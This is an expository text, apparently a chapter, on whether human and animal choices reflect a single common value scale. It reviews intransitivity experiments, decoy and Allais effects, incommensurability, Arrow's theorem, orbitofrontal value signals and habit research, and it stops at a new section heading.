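Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, offered students five gambles. Each gamble's card stated the payoff and showed a disc, partly black and partly white. A student who played a gamble won the payoff if a spinner stopped on black.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
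| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Neighbouring gambles differ by 25 cents in payoff, which is easy to read off the card, and by 1/24 in the chance of winning, which is hard to see on a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances and take the higher payoff, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in chances is four times as large between a and e, so the same people might notice it and choose e over a. Those five choices form a circle, as Ben's did when he bought apples on Monday and pears on Friday, so no utility function can reproduce them.

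Tversky tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose choices leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions they chose 20 times between each pair, with other gambles mixed in so they would not remember their earlier answers. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. The noise in the logit model can't explain this. In that model people choose the option with the higher V more than half the time, so V would have to fall at every step from a to e, and people would then usually choose a over e. Six of the eight participants made circular choices like these. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

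Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that somebody whose preferences vary from day to day can produce such circles without ever having circular preferences. In their example, an adviser always meets a student at the place nearest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she ranks the alumni centre first, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays her order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Her choices are consistent on any one day, but over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three.

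Variation of this sort can't produce just any pattern. Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%. If this person had a consistent ranking at every moment, both preferences must have held together at least 30% of the time, because 70% and 60% add up to 130%. At those moments a must also have ranked above e. In general, if P(x,y) is the chance of choosing x over y, then

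P(x,z) ≥ P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1.

The participant chose a over e only 3 times out of 20 (15%), which is too low, but Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that departures as large as this participant's would occur by chance about a third of the time. Only one of the eight participants had a statistically significant departure from the condition. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of five gambles. Two of the 54 resulting tests, both from the same student, showed a significant departure, and chance alone would produce two or three.

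This defence keeps transitivity but gives up the fixed scale. Five gambles can be ranked in 120 ways, and the model allows a person to switch among these rankings in any proportions. The adviser's rule stays the same only because it takes account of where she is.

### Later tests of transitivity

More recent work suggests that some of the circles are real. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications. The five studies had 116 participants, 90 of whom took more than a preliminary test. For 26 of those 90, the best model predicted circles in what they chose most often. Its predictions also broke the condition that Regenwetter and colleagues use, so changing rankings could not explain them. For another 15, the best model predicted circles that changing rankings could also have produced.

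Ranyard and colleagues also checked whether people who showed circles in one set of choices showed them again in another, since circles that arose by chance would not carry over. In four of the studies, they used the first set to predict who would show circles in the second. They found strong support for a circular model in 20 of the 29 people they predicted would show circles, but in only 5 of the 31 others they tested.

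*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) used decision times to test whether circles come from slips. People decide more slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when slips are most likely, so circles that come from slips should usually include a slow decision. In two existing datasets, 54% and 90% of the circles consisted entirely of decisions that were fast for that person. A stricter version of the test identified circles that no combination of transitive preferences and noise could produce, even if the preferences change. One of the two datasets is also among those that Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed, so the studies are not entirely independent.

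There is now fairly good evidence that some people's choices really are circular, but only for a minority of people choosing among gambles that Tversky designed to produce such choices. We can infer little from it about how often people make circular choices between flats or jobs. There is less support for Tversky's explanation, which is that people ignore one attribute until the difference in it is large enough. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people fit any model of this kind. In the data that Ranyard and colleagues studied, most people with circular choices seem to have weighed the difference in chances against the difference in payoffs.

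### A third option that changes the choice between two others

Suppose a second clinic offers Ana a job. It matches the first clinic on pay (5 out of 10) but is slightly worse on free time (5 instead of 6) and usefulness (7 instead of 8). Nobody with Ana's three concerns would pick it over the first clinic. It scores 5.4 at her weights, and under the logit rule with μ = 1, adding it lowers the chance that she chooses the first clinic from 43% to 34%.

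Marketing researchers reported in 1982 that an inferior option like this can have the opposite effect. Suppose 43 out of 100 people in Ana's position choose the clinic over the bank, but 50 out of 100 choose the same clinic once the second clinic is on offer. This is called the attraction effect, or decoy effect.

No fixed scale with added noise can produce this pattern, whatever form the noise takes. Suppose each option's utility is U = V + ε, where V is its fixed value and ε is the noise, and a new option does not change the utilities of the others. Whenever the first clinic has the highest U of the three jobs, it also has a higher U than the bank, so it can't win more often against two rivals than against one. The same reasoning rules out the explanation that a person switches among several consistent rankings, so the defence that Regenwetter and colleagues offer for circular choices does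 not help here.

The attraction effect is well known but hard to reproduce. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, suggest that it may occur only when a number represents every attribute, as with a toaster oven whose durability is 7.2 and ease of cleaning 5.5. It typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, report 91 attempts to produce it across 23 classes of product, of which only 11 succeeded reliably. This suggests that a decoy seldom makes much difference, but it does not show that the effect is imaginary, because only about five attempts would have succeeded if the effect did not exist and each attempt had a 5% chance of a false positive.

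Another limit is that researchers have studied the effect only in people who were close to indifferent between the two main options (Crosetto and Gaudeul, 2016). A second clinic will probably not change the mind of someone who strongly prefers the bank. A fixed scale may therefore describe most of a person's choices well but describe the close ones poorly.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pattern in choices about risk. The table shows the prizes, in millions, for four gambles. In each gamble, you draw one of 100 lottery tickets.

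| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain. Many of the same people choose D over C, because D's 10% chance of winning feels much like C's 11% chance and D's prize is five times as large.

Nobody who maximises expected utility can make both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Choosing A over B implies

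u(1) > 0.01·u(0) + 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1), so 0.11·u(1) > 0.01·u(0) + 0.10·u(5).

Choosing D over C implies

0.90·u(0) + 0.10·u(5) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0), so 0.01·u(0) + 0.10·u(5) > 0.11·u(1).

The two conclusions contradict each other whatever the utilities are. In the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they should not affect either choice. Without those tickets, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D.

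Noise is a more plausible explanation for a related pattern, the common ratio effect. Suppose 80% of people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. If both chances are divided by four, the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The difference in expected utility is also a quarter as large, and the logit rule predicts that only 59% will choose the smaller prize. Noise could explain some of the shift towards the riskier gamble, although in this model it could never push the share choosing the smaller prize below 50%. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues analysed new experimental data with a method that does not depend on any particular model of noise. They found systematic preferences behind both this pattern and the kind Allais described.

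Even so, the Allais choices refute only one way of calculating the value of a gamble. No gamble appears in both choices, so there is no circle, and a single ranking can easily put A above B and D above C. All it takes is a formula that treats probabilities differently. Suppose people treat a chance p as if it were w(p), where w(0.10) = 0.19, w(0.11) = 0.20, w(0.99) = 0.91 and w(1) = 1. Let the utilities of the prizes be 0, 1 and 1.3. In the later version of prospect theory, the best prize gets the weight w of its own chance, and the next best gets whatever its chance adds to w. The values are then:

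- A: 1
- B: 0.19 × 1.3 + (0.91 − 0.19) × 1 = 0.967
- C: 0.20 × 1 = 0.20
- D: 0.19 × 1.3 = 0.247

The model now ranks A above B and D above C, because going from 99% to 100% adds much more value than going from 10% to 11%. This repair needs one extra curve, which can stay the same for every gamble. But the model still can't reproduce Tversky's circles, because the formula gives each gamble a single number. The statistician L. J. Savage made the Allais choices himself and then concluded that they were a mistake. Whether he was right is a separate question about how people ought to choose.

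### No common unit and no ranking

Some philosophers think a single scale fails for the deeper reason that certain values have no common measure. The idea comes from ancient Greek mathematics. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, even though the diagonal is clearly longer.

Chang's *Introduction* (1997), which opens a collection on the subject, therefore separates two ideas that other writers often treat as one. Things are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures them precisely. They are *incomparable* if nothing positive can be said about how they compare, so they cannot be placed in one ranking. Incommensurable things may still be comparable, as the side and diagonal of a square are.

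Incommensurability alone is a limited problem for a latent-value model. The person who would not work for an arms manufacturer at any salary does not fit Ana's weighted sum, but they may still be able to rank every job they could take, with all the arms jobs at the bottom. A utility function can represent any ranking of a finite list. Incomparability is a more serious problem because it leaves no complete ranking to represent.

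The main argument that some options are incomparable is the one Chang named the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, say with a little more pay, is better than the original legal career.
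3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the two original careers were not equally good, because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other.

If the argument works, the legal career is neither better than the musical one, nor worse, nor equally good. No numbers can represent this, because step 1 would require V(law) = V(music), and by step 2 the improved legal career would then rank above the musical one, which contradicts step 3.

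One reply is that the person doesn't know which career is better, and still doesn't know after a small pay rise. On that view, a single scale still ranks the careers, but the person doesn't know where each one falls on it. The philosopher John Broome attributes the difficulty to vagueness in "better than", which has borderline cases where it is neither true nor false that one career is better.

Chang replies that the careers may be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, but their fields are so different that calling them equally creative seems wrong too. Chang then imagines a sculptor so much less creative than Michelangelo that he is clearly less creative than Mozart as well. This sculptor could improve in small steps until he matched Michelangelo, and Chang finds it implausible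 that any one step could make him incomparable with Mozart. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, even though none of the three usual relations (more, less or equally creative) holds between them. Chang doubts that any options are incomparable. But neither vagueness nor parity restores a scale that gives each career one exact number.

People sometimes behave as if they had no ranking. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, describe experiments in which participants compared apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. Some participants could answer "cannot compare" instead of stating a preference or indifference, and they chose that answer almost 20% of the time. Without it, they would apparently have said they were indifferent. Tversky's participants could give neither answer, because they had to pick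 a gamble every time. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise this design because a forced choice can look like a preference when the person has none.

### Covering values

Many claims that two things are incomparable leave out what the comparison is for. Chang points out that cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, though people say the two can't be compared. Oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy. Chang calls the respect in which we compare things the *covering value*, and argues that every comparison needs one. A covering value may be broad and have several parts. For example, the judge of a piano competition compares the players' musical talent, which includes delightful phrasing.

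Walasek and Brown build a theory of behaviour on this idea. They claim that people compare options only by covering values, that these values change with a person's goals and bodily state, and that there is no universal value above them. Somebody might prefer a sorbet when thirsty and chips when hungry. These choices look inconsistent only if we assume that both serve the same value.

Walasek and Brown's main example is a university choosing between two researchers. Candidate A has an h-index (a citation-based measure) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. Candidate B has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. If only research matters, the university should choose A, and if only teaching matters, it should choose B. If both matter, Walasek and Brown say there is no further value, "academic quality", by which to judge whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.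 Chang's covering values can be broad, so she could accept a value like academic quality. The theory depends on Walasek and Brown's stronger claim that no such value exists.

Trade-offs are still possible within one covering value. Being outgoing and being conscientious might both help a person teach, with being outgoing mattering more. The order might be reversed for research. A model would then need a separate set of weights for each covering value, but most models, like Ana's, have only one.

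Walasek and Brown describe two ways to choose when several covering values matter at once. A person can decide by one value and ignore the rest, or count how many values favour each option. Either way, the person needs to know only how the options rank on each value, not how far apart they are.

### The comparison with voting

Choosing by ranks creates a problem familiar from elections. Walasek and Brown illustrate it with three apartments, where 1 is the best rank.

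| | Location | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Apartment 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Apartment 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on location and size. Apartment 2 beats apartment 3 on location and rent. But apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on rent and size, so counting wins gives a circular ranking.

When options are compared by rank, a third option can also change the choice between two others. For example, a renter might add four criteria to location, rent and size. The apartments rank in the same order on facilities and lighting as on location, on parking as on rent, and on decoration as on size. Apartment 1 now wins because it comes first on three criteria, while apartments 2 and 3 each come first on two. But if somebody else rents apartment 2, apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on four of the seven criteria.

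The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no way of counting avoids all such trouble. Suppose a rule has to turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. If everybody prefers x to y, the rule must rank x above y. Its ranking of x and y must also depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow showed that only a dictatorship, in which one individual's ranking always decides, meets these conditions. Walasek and Brown put covering values in the place of voters. A person who always chose by location would be consistent, but would ignore rent and size whenever location favoured one apartment.

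The theorem shows that reversals must be possible, but Walasek and Brown sometimes make the stronger claim that they are inevitable. If the same apartment is the cheapest, the largest and the best located, the count causes no reversal. Walasek and Brown also acknowledge that the problem disappears if people can use more than ranks, or if the rankings follow certain patterns.

Instead of a universal scale, Walasek and Brown favour simple rules of thumb and models based on rank. In one such model, *decision by sampling*, people judge an amount by comparing it with others that come to mind. Somebody who thinks of two lower incomes and six higher ones gives their own a value of 2/8, or 0.25. Another model treats a person's goals as voters who each rank the options. Depending on how it counts the votes, it can reproduce the attraction effect and a tendency to pick the middle option. But Walasek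 and Brown note that the voters' rankings come from random utilities, so the model still relies on a common scale.

Their behavioural evidence is only suggestive. They deliberately leave out choices between gambles, so neither Tversky's gambles nor the Allais choices directly support their theory, and they rely more on effects like the decoy effect, which often fail to appear. They also cite a finding that what people pay to avoid pain depends heavily on how much money they have available. A model with a common scale would predict something similar, since a dollar matters less to someone who has more money. Finally, they expect that decoys would stop working if an experimenter told people to choose a smartphone mainly by its battery life. They are probably right, but a single-scale model would predict the same result, because the instruction tells people which attribute to weight heavily.

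### Making context part of the scale

Defenders of a single scale can put the context into the formula. They replace V(x) with a fixed function V(x, c), where c covers anything else that matters, such as thirst, the person's current goal or the other options on offer. Suppose adding the second clinic lowers Ana's weight on pay from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises her weight on free time from 0.3 to 0.4, while usefulness stays at 0.2. The first clinic then scores 6.0 and the bank 5.6, so adding the decoy leads her to choose the first clinic.

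With enough freedom in c, this reply can fit any data, just as Ben's choices could be fitted by treating apples on Monday and apples on Friday as different goods. But that freedom can make the description far more complex. A fixed scale for 20 options needs 19 numbers, because only the differences between utilities matter. If an option's value can depend on which other option it faces, there are 190 pairs to describe. If it can depend on everything on offer, there are more than a million possible sets of options.

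But context need not be so expensive. Tversky's five gambles form ten pairs, and a model with no restrictions uses ten numbers to describe how often somebody chooses each gamble over another. Ranyard and colleagues' model uses two. Let k be the number of steps between two gambles, so that k is 1 for a and b and 4 for a and e. For Tversky's first participant, the fitted chance of choosing the higher payoff is

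P = 1 / [1 + e^−(2.52 − 0.98k)].

| Steps apart | Model | What the participant did, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 81% |
| 2 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 40% | 43% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% |

A fixed scale with a freely fitted utility for each gamble would need four numbers and still fail to reproduce the circular preferences. Letting the comparison affect the choice makes this account simpler and more accurate, because a single rule with two numbers fixes in advance how it does so. The rule covers only five gambles, though, and nothing suggests that the same two numbers would help predict this person's choice of apartment.

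Walasek and Brown's theory needs a similar rule. If a researcher may decide after a choice which covering value the person was using, the theory fits every choice as easily as V(x, c) does. They admit that they have no general account of which value comes first, and that giving up the common scale makes everyday decisions harder to study. They consider analysing the reasons people give in their own words a promising method.

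The two accounts do make different predictions when the context stays the same and the stakes change. Suppose the university cares about both research and teaching, and candidate A's h-index rises from 62 to 150. A already wins on research, so counting wins gives the same result as before. On a common scale, a large enough lead in research should eventually make up for weaker teaching.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron thinks that even easy choices show people making such trade-offs. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would accept treatment without hesitation if it raised the risk of miscarriage by only 1 in 100,000. Walasek and Brown reply that a simpler rule, such as ignoring very small risks, could lead to the same choice. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking people about increasing risks of miscarriage and infections of varying severity. If the highest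 risk people accept rises smoothly with the severity of the infection, they are weighing one danger against the other, and a common scale describes at least that decision better than a rule of thumb.

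## What brain and habit experiments say about a common scale

Observing people's choices may never be enough to tell whether they weigh options on a common scale or follow rules of thumb that look like weighing. Many economists don't think they need to know. As Hayden and Niv (2021) recount in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Milton Friedman compared decision-makers to a skilled billiards player, who shoots as if using geometry but doesn't know any. Neuroscientists have often taken utility more literally and searched the brain for a signal that plays the role of V. Finding one would support Dietrich and List's view that preferences are real causes of behaviour.

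### Trading apple juice for grape

The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad repeatedly offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts while recording single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just behind the eyes. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that prefers grape juice to apple juice but, when offered one unit of grape or three of apple, takes the grape only half the time. One unit of grape is therefore worth three of apple to that monkey. If value rises in proportion to the amount, we can put every offer on one scale, measured in units of apple.

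| Offer | Value of the grape | Value of the apple | Usual choice | Value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | 3 | 2 | Grape | 3 |
| 2 grape or 3 apple | 6 | 3 | Grape | 6 |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | 3 | 6 | Apple | 6 |

One group of neurons fired at about the same rate whether the monkey chose two units of grape or six of apple. These cells followed the last column of the table. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes two other groups. Some cells followed the value of one juice, like the column for apple, whether or not the monkey chose it. The firing of others depended only on which juice the monkey chose. The cells' firing didn't depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared on or the direction the monkey had to look to choose it.

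In a later study, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad offered three juices in pairs. Cells that responded to juice B fired at the same rate whether the alternative was the better juice A or the worse juice C. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that choices based on such cells must be transitive. When choices follow value, they can be circular, like those Tversky observed, only if an option's value changes with the alternative.

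In an earlier experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, however, neurons responded weakly to B when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Hayden and Niv conclude that such cells reflect the result of a comparison rather than the values that went into it. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think the cells adapt to the range of values on offer, so that the same range of firing rates can cover small values in one setting and large ones in another. Suppose a cell can fire up to 20 times a second. If recent offers have ranged in value from 0 to 4, an offer worth 4 produces 20 spikes a second. After the cell has adapted to a range of 0 to 8, the same offer produces only 10. Full adjustment seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials, which would explain why the cells looked stable in the later experiment, where the juices changed from one trial to the next.

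Adaptation plausibly reconciles the two findings, but it limits what we can conclude from the cells. The same firing rate can represent different values, depending on the recent range of values. The cells may represent all the juices in an experiment on one scale without putting juices, flats and careers on the same scale.

### Money, food and faces

Researchers have also used brain imaging to look for a common scale in people. Walasek and Brown argue against a universal scale but accept that parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex respond to the value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. The studies that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review cover trade-offs between money and food, between money and delay, and, in imagined emergencies, between the number of lives at risk and the chance of a successful rescue. All found activity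 related to value in the medial or central orbitofrontal cortex. According to *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a meta-analysis found several regions that responded to the value of rewards, but when each type of reward was analysed separately, only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded to the value of every type.

A common scale in the brain would explain this, but there are other explanations. A scanner measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each containing a huge number of neurons, so some neurons in a block could respond to money and others to food. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* raises another problem. A large reward is more valuable than a small one, but it is also more salient, meaning that it draws more attention and causes more arousal, so an experiment that uses only rewards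 cannot easily separate value from salience. Including punishments helps, because a severe electric shock is highly salient but has a very low value.

Hayden and Niv add that most orbitofrontal neurons show no relationship with value. Of the rest, some fire more as value rises and others fire less. If an experiment has only three options and each neuron responds to some of them more than others, a few neurons will fire in order of value by chance. Value-like signals also appear in surprisingly many brain areas. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, mention even the primary visual cortex, where value probably modifies a signal that mainly serves another function.

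Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, tried to separate general value signals from those specific to one sense. Twenty people chose between tones, between coloured patterns, or between a tone and a pattern, while the chance that each would pay out kept changing. Areas of the orbitofrontal cortex tracked the value of tones and patterns separately, whereas the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked both. The separate signals disappeared when participants followed instructions about what to choose. The brain may therefore keep specific values alongside a general one. But every option paid in money, so the experiment doesn't show that the general signal covers different kinds of reward.

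Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. A monkey would learn that one picture signals 0.1 ml of juice and another signals 0.2 ml. It would then see two 0.1 ml offers together for the first time. Neurons that encode value should respond to the pair much as they do to the 0.2 ml picture, whereas neurons that only encode which picture is on the screen should not. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had run this test. A neuron that measured only the amount of juice would also pass, so a better version would mix the juices, to see whether one unit of grape with three of apple produces the same response as six of apple.

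### Interfering with the brain

A brain signal can follow value without affecting what an animal chooses. To test whether these signals affect choice, researchers have switched these regions off, stimulated them with electric currents and studied people with brain damage. The results differ considerably.

| Subjects | Change to the brain | Exchange rate between options | Consistency of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
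| Rats | Medial orbitofrontal cortex off | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mice | Lateral orbital area off | Erratic changes | Lower |
| Monkeys | Current of 25 to 125 microamps | Biased | Lower at 125 microamps |
| Monkeys | Current of 5 to 15 microamps | Unchanged | Lower |
| People | Ventromedial prefrontal damage | Mixed results for delay and risk | Slightly lower in some studies |

The rat result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that this region supplies the common scale. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained six rats to choose between different numbers of food pellets in flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate. They made neurons in the medial orbitofrontal cortex sensitive to light, then used a laser to suppress them while the rats chose. If the region supplied the values of the flavours, suppressing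 it should have moved the rats towards a one-for-one exchange rate, so that they took whichever offer had more pellets. The average exchange rate was 1.649 without the laser and 1.65 with it. The test could have detected a change of about a tenth.

A common scale also implies that exchange rates multiply. If one banana pellet is worth two bacon pellets, and one bacon pellet is worth three chocolate ones, then one banana pellet should be worth six chocolate ones. The rats' rates roughly followed this pattern with or without the laser. The laser did make the rats give up sooner on a task that required more and more lever presses for each pellet. Gardner and colleagues had already found that switching off the lateral orbitofrontal cortex left trading intact. They suggest that several circuits can support such choices, at least in well-practised animals, and that the orbitofrontal cortex may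 matter more when the options are new.

In mice, by contrast, choices between juices became much more erratic when Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) switched off the lateral orbital area, in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, explain that the mice fell back on routines, such as repeating their last choice or always licking on the same side. It is unclear why the rats did not do the same. The experiments differed in species, task and the exact area targeted.

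Electrical stimulation provides the best evidence that value signals affect choice. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, an earlier study from the same laboratory, reports that a low current raised the value of particular offers and biased monkeys' choices in a predictable direction. The bias depended on the range of values on offer for each juice. This fits the idea that the cells adapt to that range, so that the same few extra spikes represent more value when the range is wider.

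Ballesta and colleagues then used much weaker currents on two monkeys that saw one offer after the other. Stimulation during the first offer had little effect. Stimulation during the second, when the monkey could compare the two, made choices more variable but did not change the exchange rate. In the logit model, this would be like lowering μ without changing the ratios between the weights. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the region helps to compare values as well as represent them.

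Brain damage in people has had milder effects than this might suggest. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review by Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), describes a patient known as EVR who could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing menus and seating plans and driving to each restaurant to see how busy it was. But in group studies, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex made circular and inconsistent choices only slightly more often than usual, and one study found no increase. Their preferences varied more from one occasion to the next but were still basically transitive. Most evidence also suggests that they enjoy rewards as much as before. The region seems to make people's preferences more stable, but other parts of the brain can apparently keep them largely consistent without it.

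### Choosing without a stored value

Hayden and Niv argue that the brain does not normally assign each option a value before choosing. People may instead use shortcuts like those Walasek and Brown favour, such as deciding by a single feature. In laboratory studies, people who have to uncover information piece by piece tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, which is not how you would work out a total for each option.

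Such procedures can still produce signals that look like value. When a swarm of honeybees needs a new home, each scout checks only three or four of about 20 relevant features of a site and then advertises it to the others. A site gains support as more scouts join in. Better sites get more advertising, although no bee has worked out a site's total value.

Hayden and Niv's main alternative is that the brain learns directly which action to take. Suppose a left lever gives two drops of juice and a right lever gives three. Under the learning rule that strengthened Ana's joke-telling, the strengths of the two actions would approach 2 and 3, which are values. An animal that learns a policy instead compares each reward with the average it has been getting. If it first presses both levers equally often, the average is 2.5, so pressing right turns out 0.5 better than expected and pressing left 0.5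 worse. The tendency to press right grows until the animal never presses left. The same would happen if the right lever gave 30 drops, so we can't infer what the juice is worth from the strength of the tendency. In Hayden and Niv's example, four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops, and the final strengths are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the animal always takes the same one of the two equally good actions.

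One experiment is hard to explain with fixed values. People learned which of two options won money more often and, separately, which of two others lost money less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to choose the one that could only lose money. They had learned to pick that option and to avoid the other. This is good evidence against a single fixed scale, but it does not rule out values altogether, because a brain that recorded how good each option was relative to the one it was paired with would make the same mistake.

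The defenders had replied before the 2021 paper, to an earlier model that Hayden developed with Steven Piantadosi. In that model, people find the feature on which the options differ most and choose by that feature alone. Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in a commentary on *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, objects that this cannot work for apple and orange juice, because flavours, unlike probabilities, are not larger or smaller than one another. Padoa-Schioppa argues that people can compare the flavours only by how much they value each one.

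This is a strong objection to rules that compare features, but a weaker one to policy learning, since an animal could learn when to take the apple juice without ever scoring the flavours. Yet policy learning also needs a common scale, at an earlier stage, because the animal needs a signal that one reward was better than the other to learn which juice to choose. Hayden and Niv accept that such learning requires some common currency for rewards, although it need not be stable or transitive. The dispute is therefore partly about whether animals use the scale when they choose or when they learn. The rats' exchange rates multiplied correctly across flavours, so the rats probably had a fairly stable scale at one stage or the other, but the rates alone do not show which.

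Hayden and Niv also accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, such as when two options are very similar. If they are right, Ana might weigh up the bank and the clinic but choose her lunch in some other way.

### Working for unwanted food

Habits are a problem for any model based on value, because people may do things out of habit that they no longer have any reason to do. Psychologists study this with the outcome-devaluation test. An animal learns to press a lever for food. The researchers then make the food unattractive, either by letting the animal eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats the food. They return the animal to the lever but deliver no food, so that it cannot learn during the test that pressing now produces something unpleasant. An animal that acts on the food's current value should press less than before. If it presses just as much, it is probably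 acting out of habit.

In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams reported that the amount of training affected whether rats kept pressing a lever for food after illness had put them off it. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less, while rats that had made 500 presses kept pressing much like rats that still liked the food. Before the food lost its appeal, a utility function could have described both groups equally well.

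In a version for monkeys, the animals choose between objects they associate with different foods. As Barack (2025) explains in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, healthy monkeys that have filled up on their favourite food usually switch to the object for the other food. Monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex typically keep choosing the object for their favourite, although they learned the associations as well as healthy monkeys did. Messimeris and colleagues report a similar failure in people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Either group might have been acting out of habit, or might have been relying on an outdated value. Temporary inactivation in monkeys supports the second possibility. Switching off the back part of the central orbitofrontal cortex caused the failure only if done before the meal, and switching off the front part only if done afterwards.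 The back part may update the food's value, and the front part may retrieve it.

Attempts to produce habits in healthy people have had mixed results. Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported an apparent success in 2009. People pressed buttons to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those with three days did not. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to show that longer training creates habits, including two attempts to repeat the 2009 study. A preregistered study by four laboratories in 2022 also found no overall effect of training.

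These failures don't show that people lack habits. A few hours of pressing buttons is little compared with years of checking a phone, and participants who know they are in an experiment may pay unusual attention to what they do. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues found habits by putting people under time pressure. Participants practised pressing a key for each symbol over several days, then learned to press different keys. They did well when they had time to prepare, but often pressed the old key when they had to respond very quickly. Habits may therefore be present but hidden when people have time to override them. The evidence that more training makes behaviour insensitive to what one wants is still much weaker for people than for rats.

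### Adding habits to the model

A model could allow for habits by adding a habit strength H, which grows as a person repeats an act and does not fall when they stop wanting the result. Suppose checking her phone is worth 3 to Ana when she expects a message and 0 when she knows that none can arrive, while leaving it alone is always worth 2. If we use V + H in the logit rule, with μ = 1 and H = 0 for leaving the phone alone, the chance that she checks it is:

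| | Expecting a message | Knowing none can arrive |
|---|---|---|
| New habit (H = 0.5) | 82% | 18% |
| Old habit (H = 3) | 98% | 73% |

An observer who watches Ana only on days when she expects messages cannot separate V from H. A value of 6 with no habit would give the same 98% as a value of 3 with a habit strength of 3. The observer can tell them apart only when what Ana has to gain changes, which is why the devaluation test is useful.

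A defender of a single scale could include H in V and say that Ana values the act of checking her phone. Hayden and Niv warn that this becomes circular if values can depend freely on what a person has just done, much as V(x, c) can fit any choices when c is unrestricted. Measuring H in advance, from how often Ana has checked before, would avoid the circularity, but then part of the explanation would be what she has repeated rather than what she values. To cover all her behaviour, the model would need a separate H for each of her habits, however few values she has.

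## Measuring how much of behaviour a value model explains

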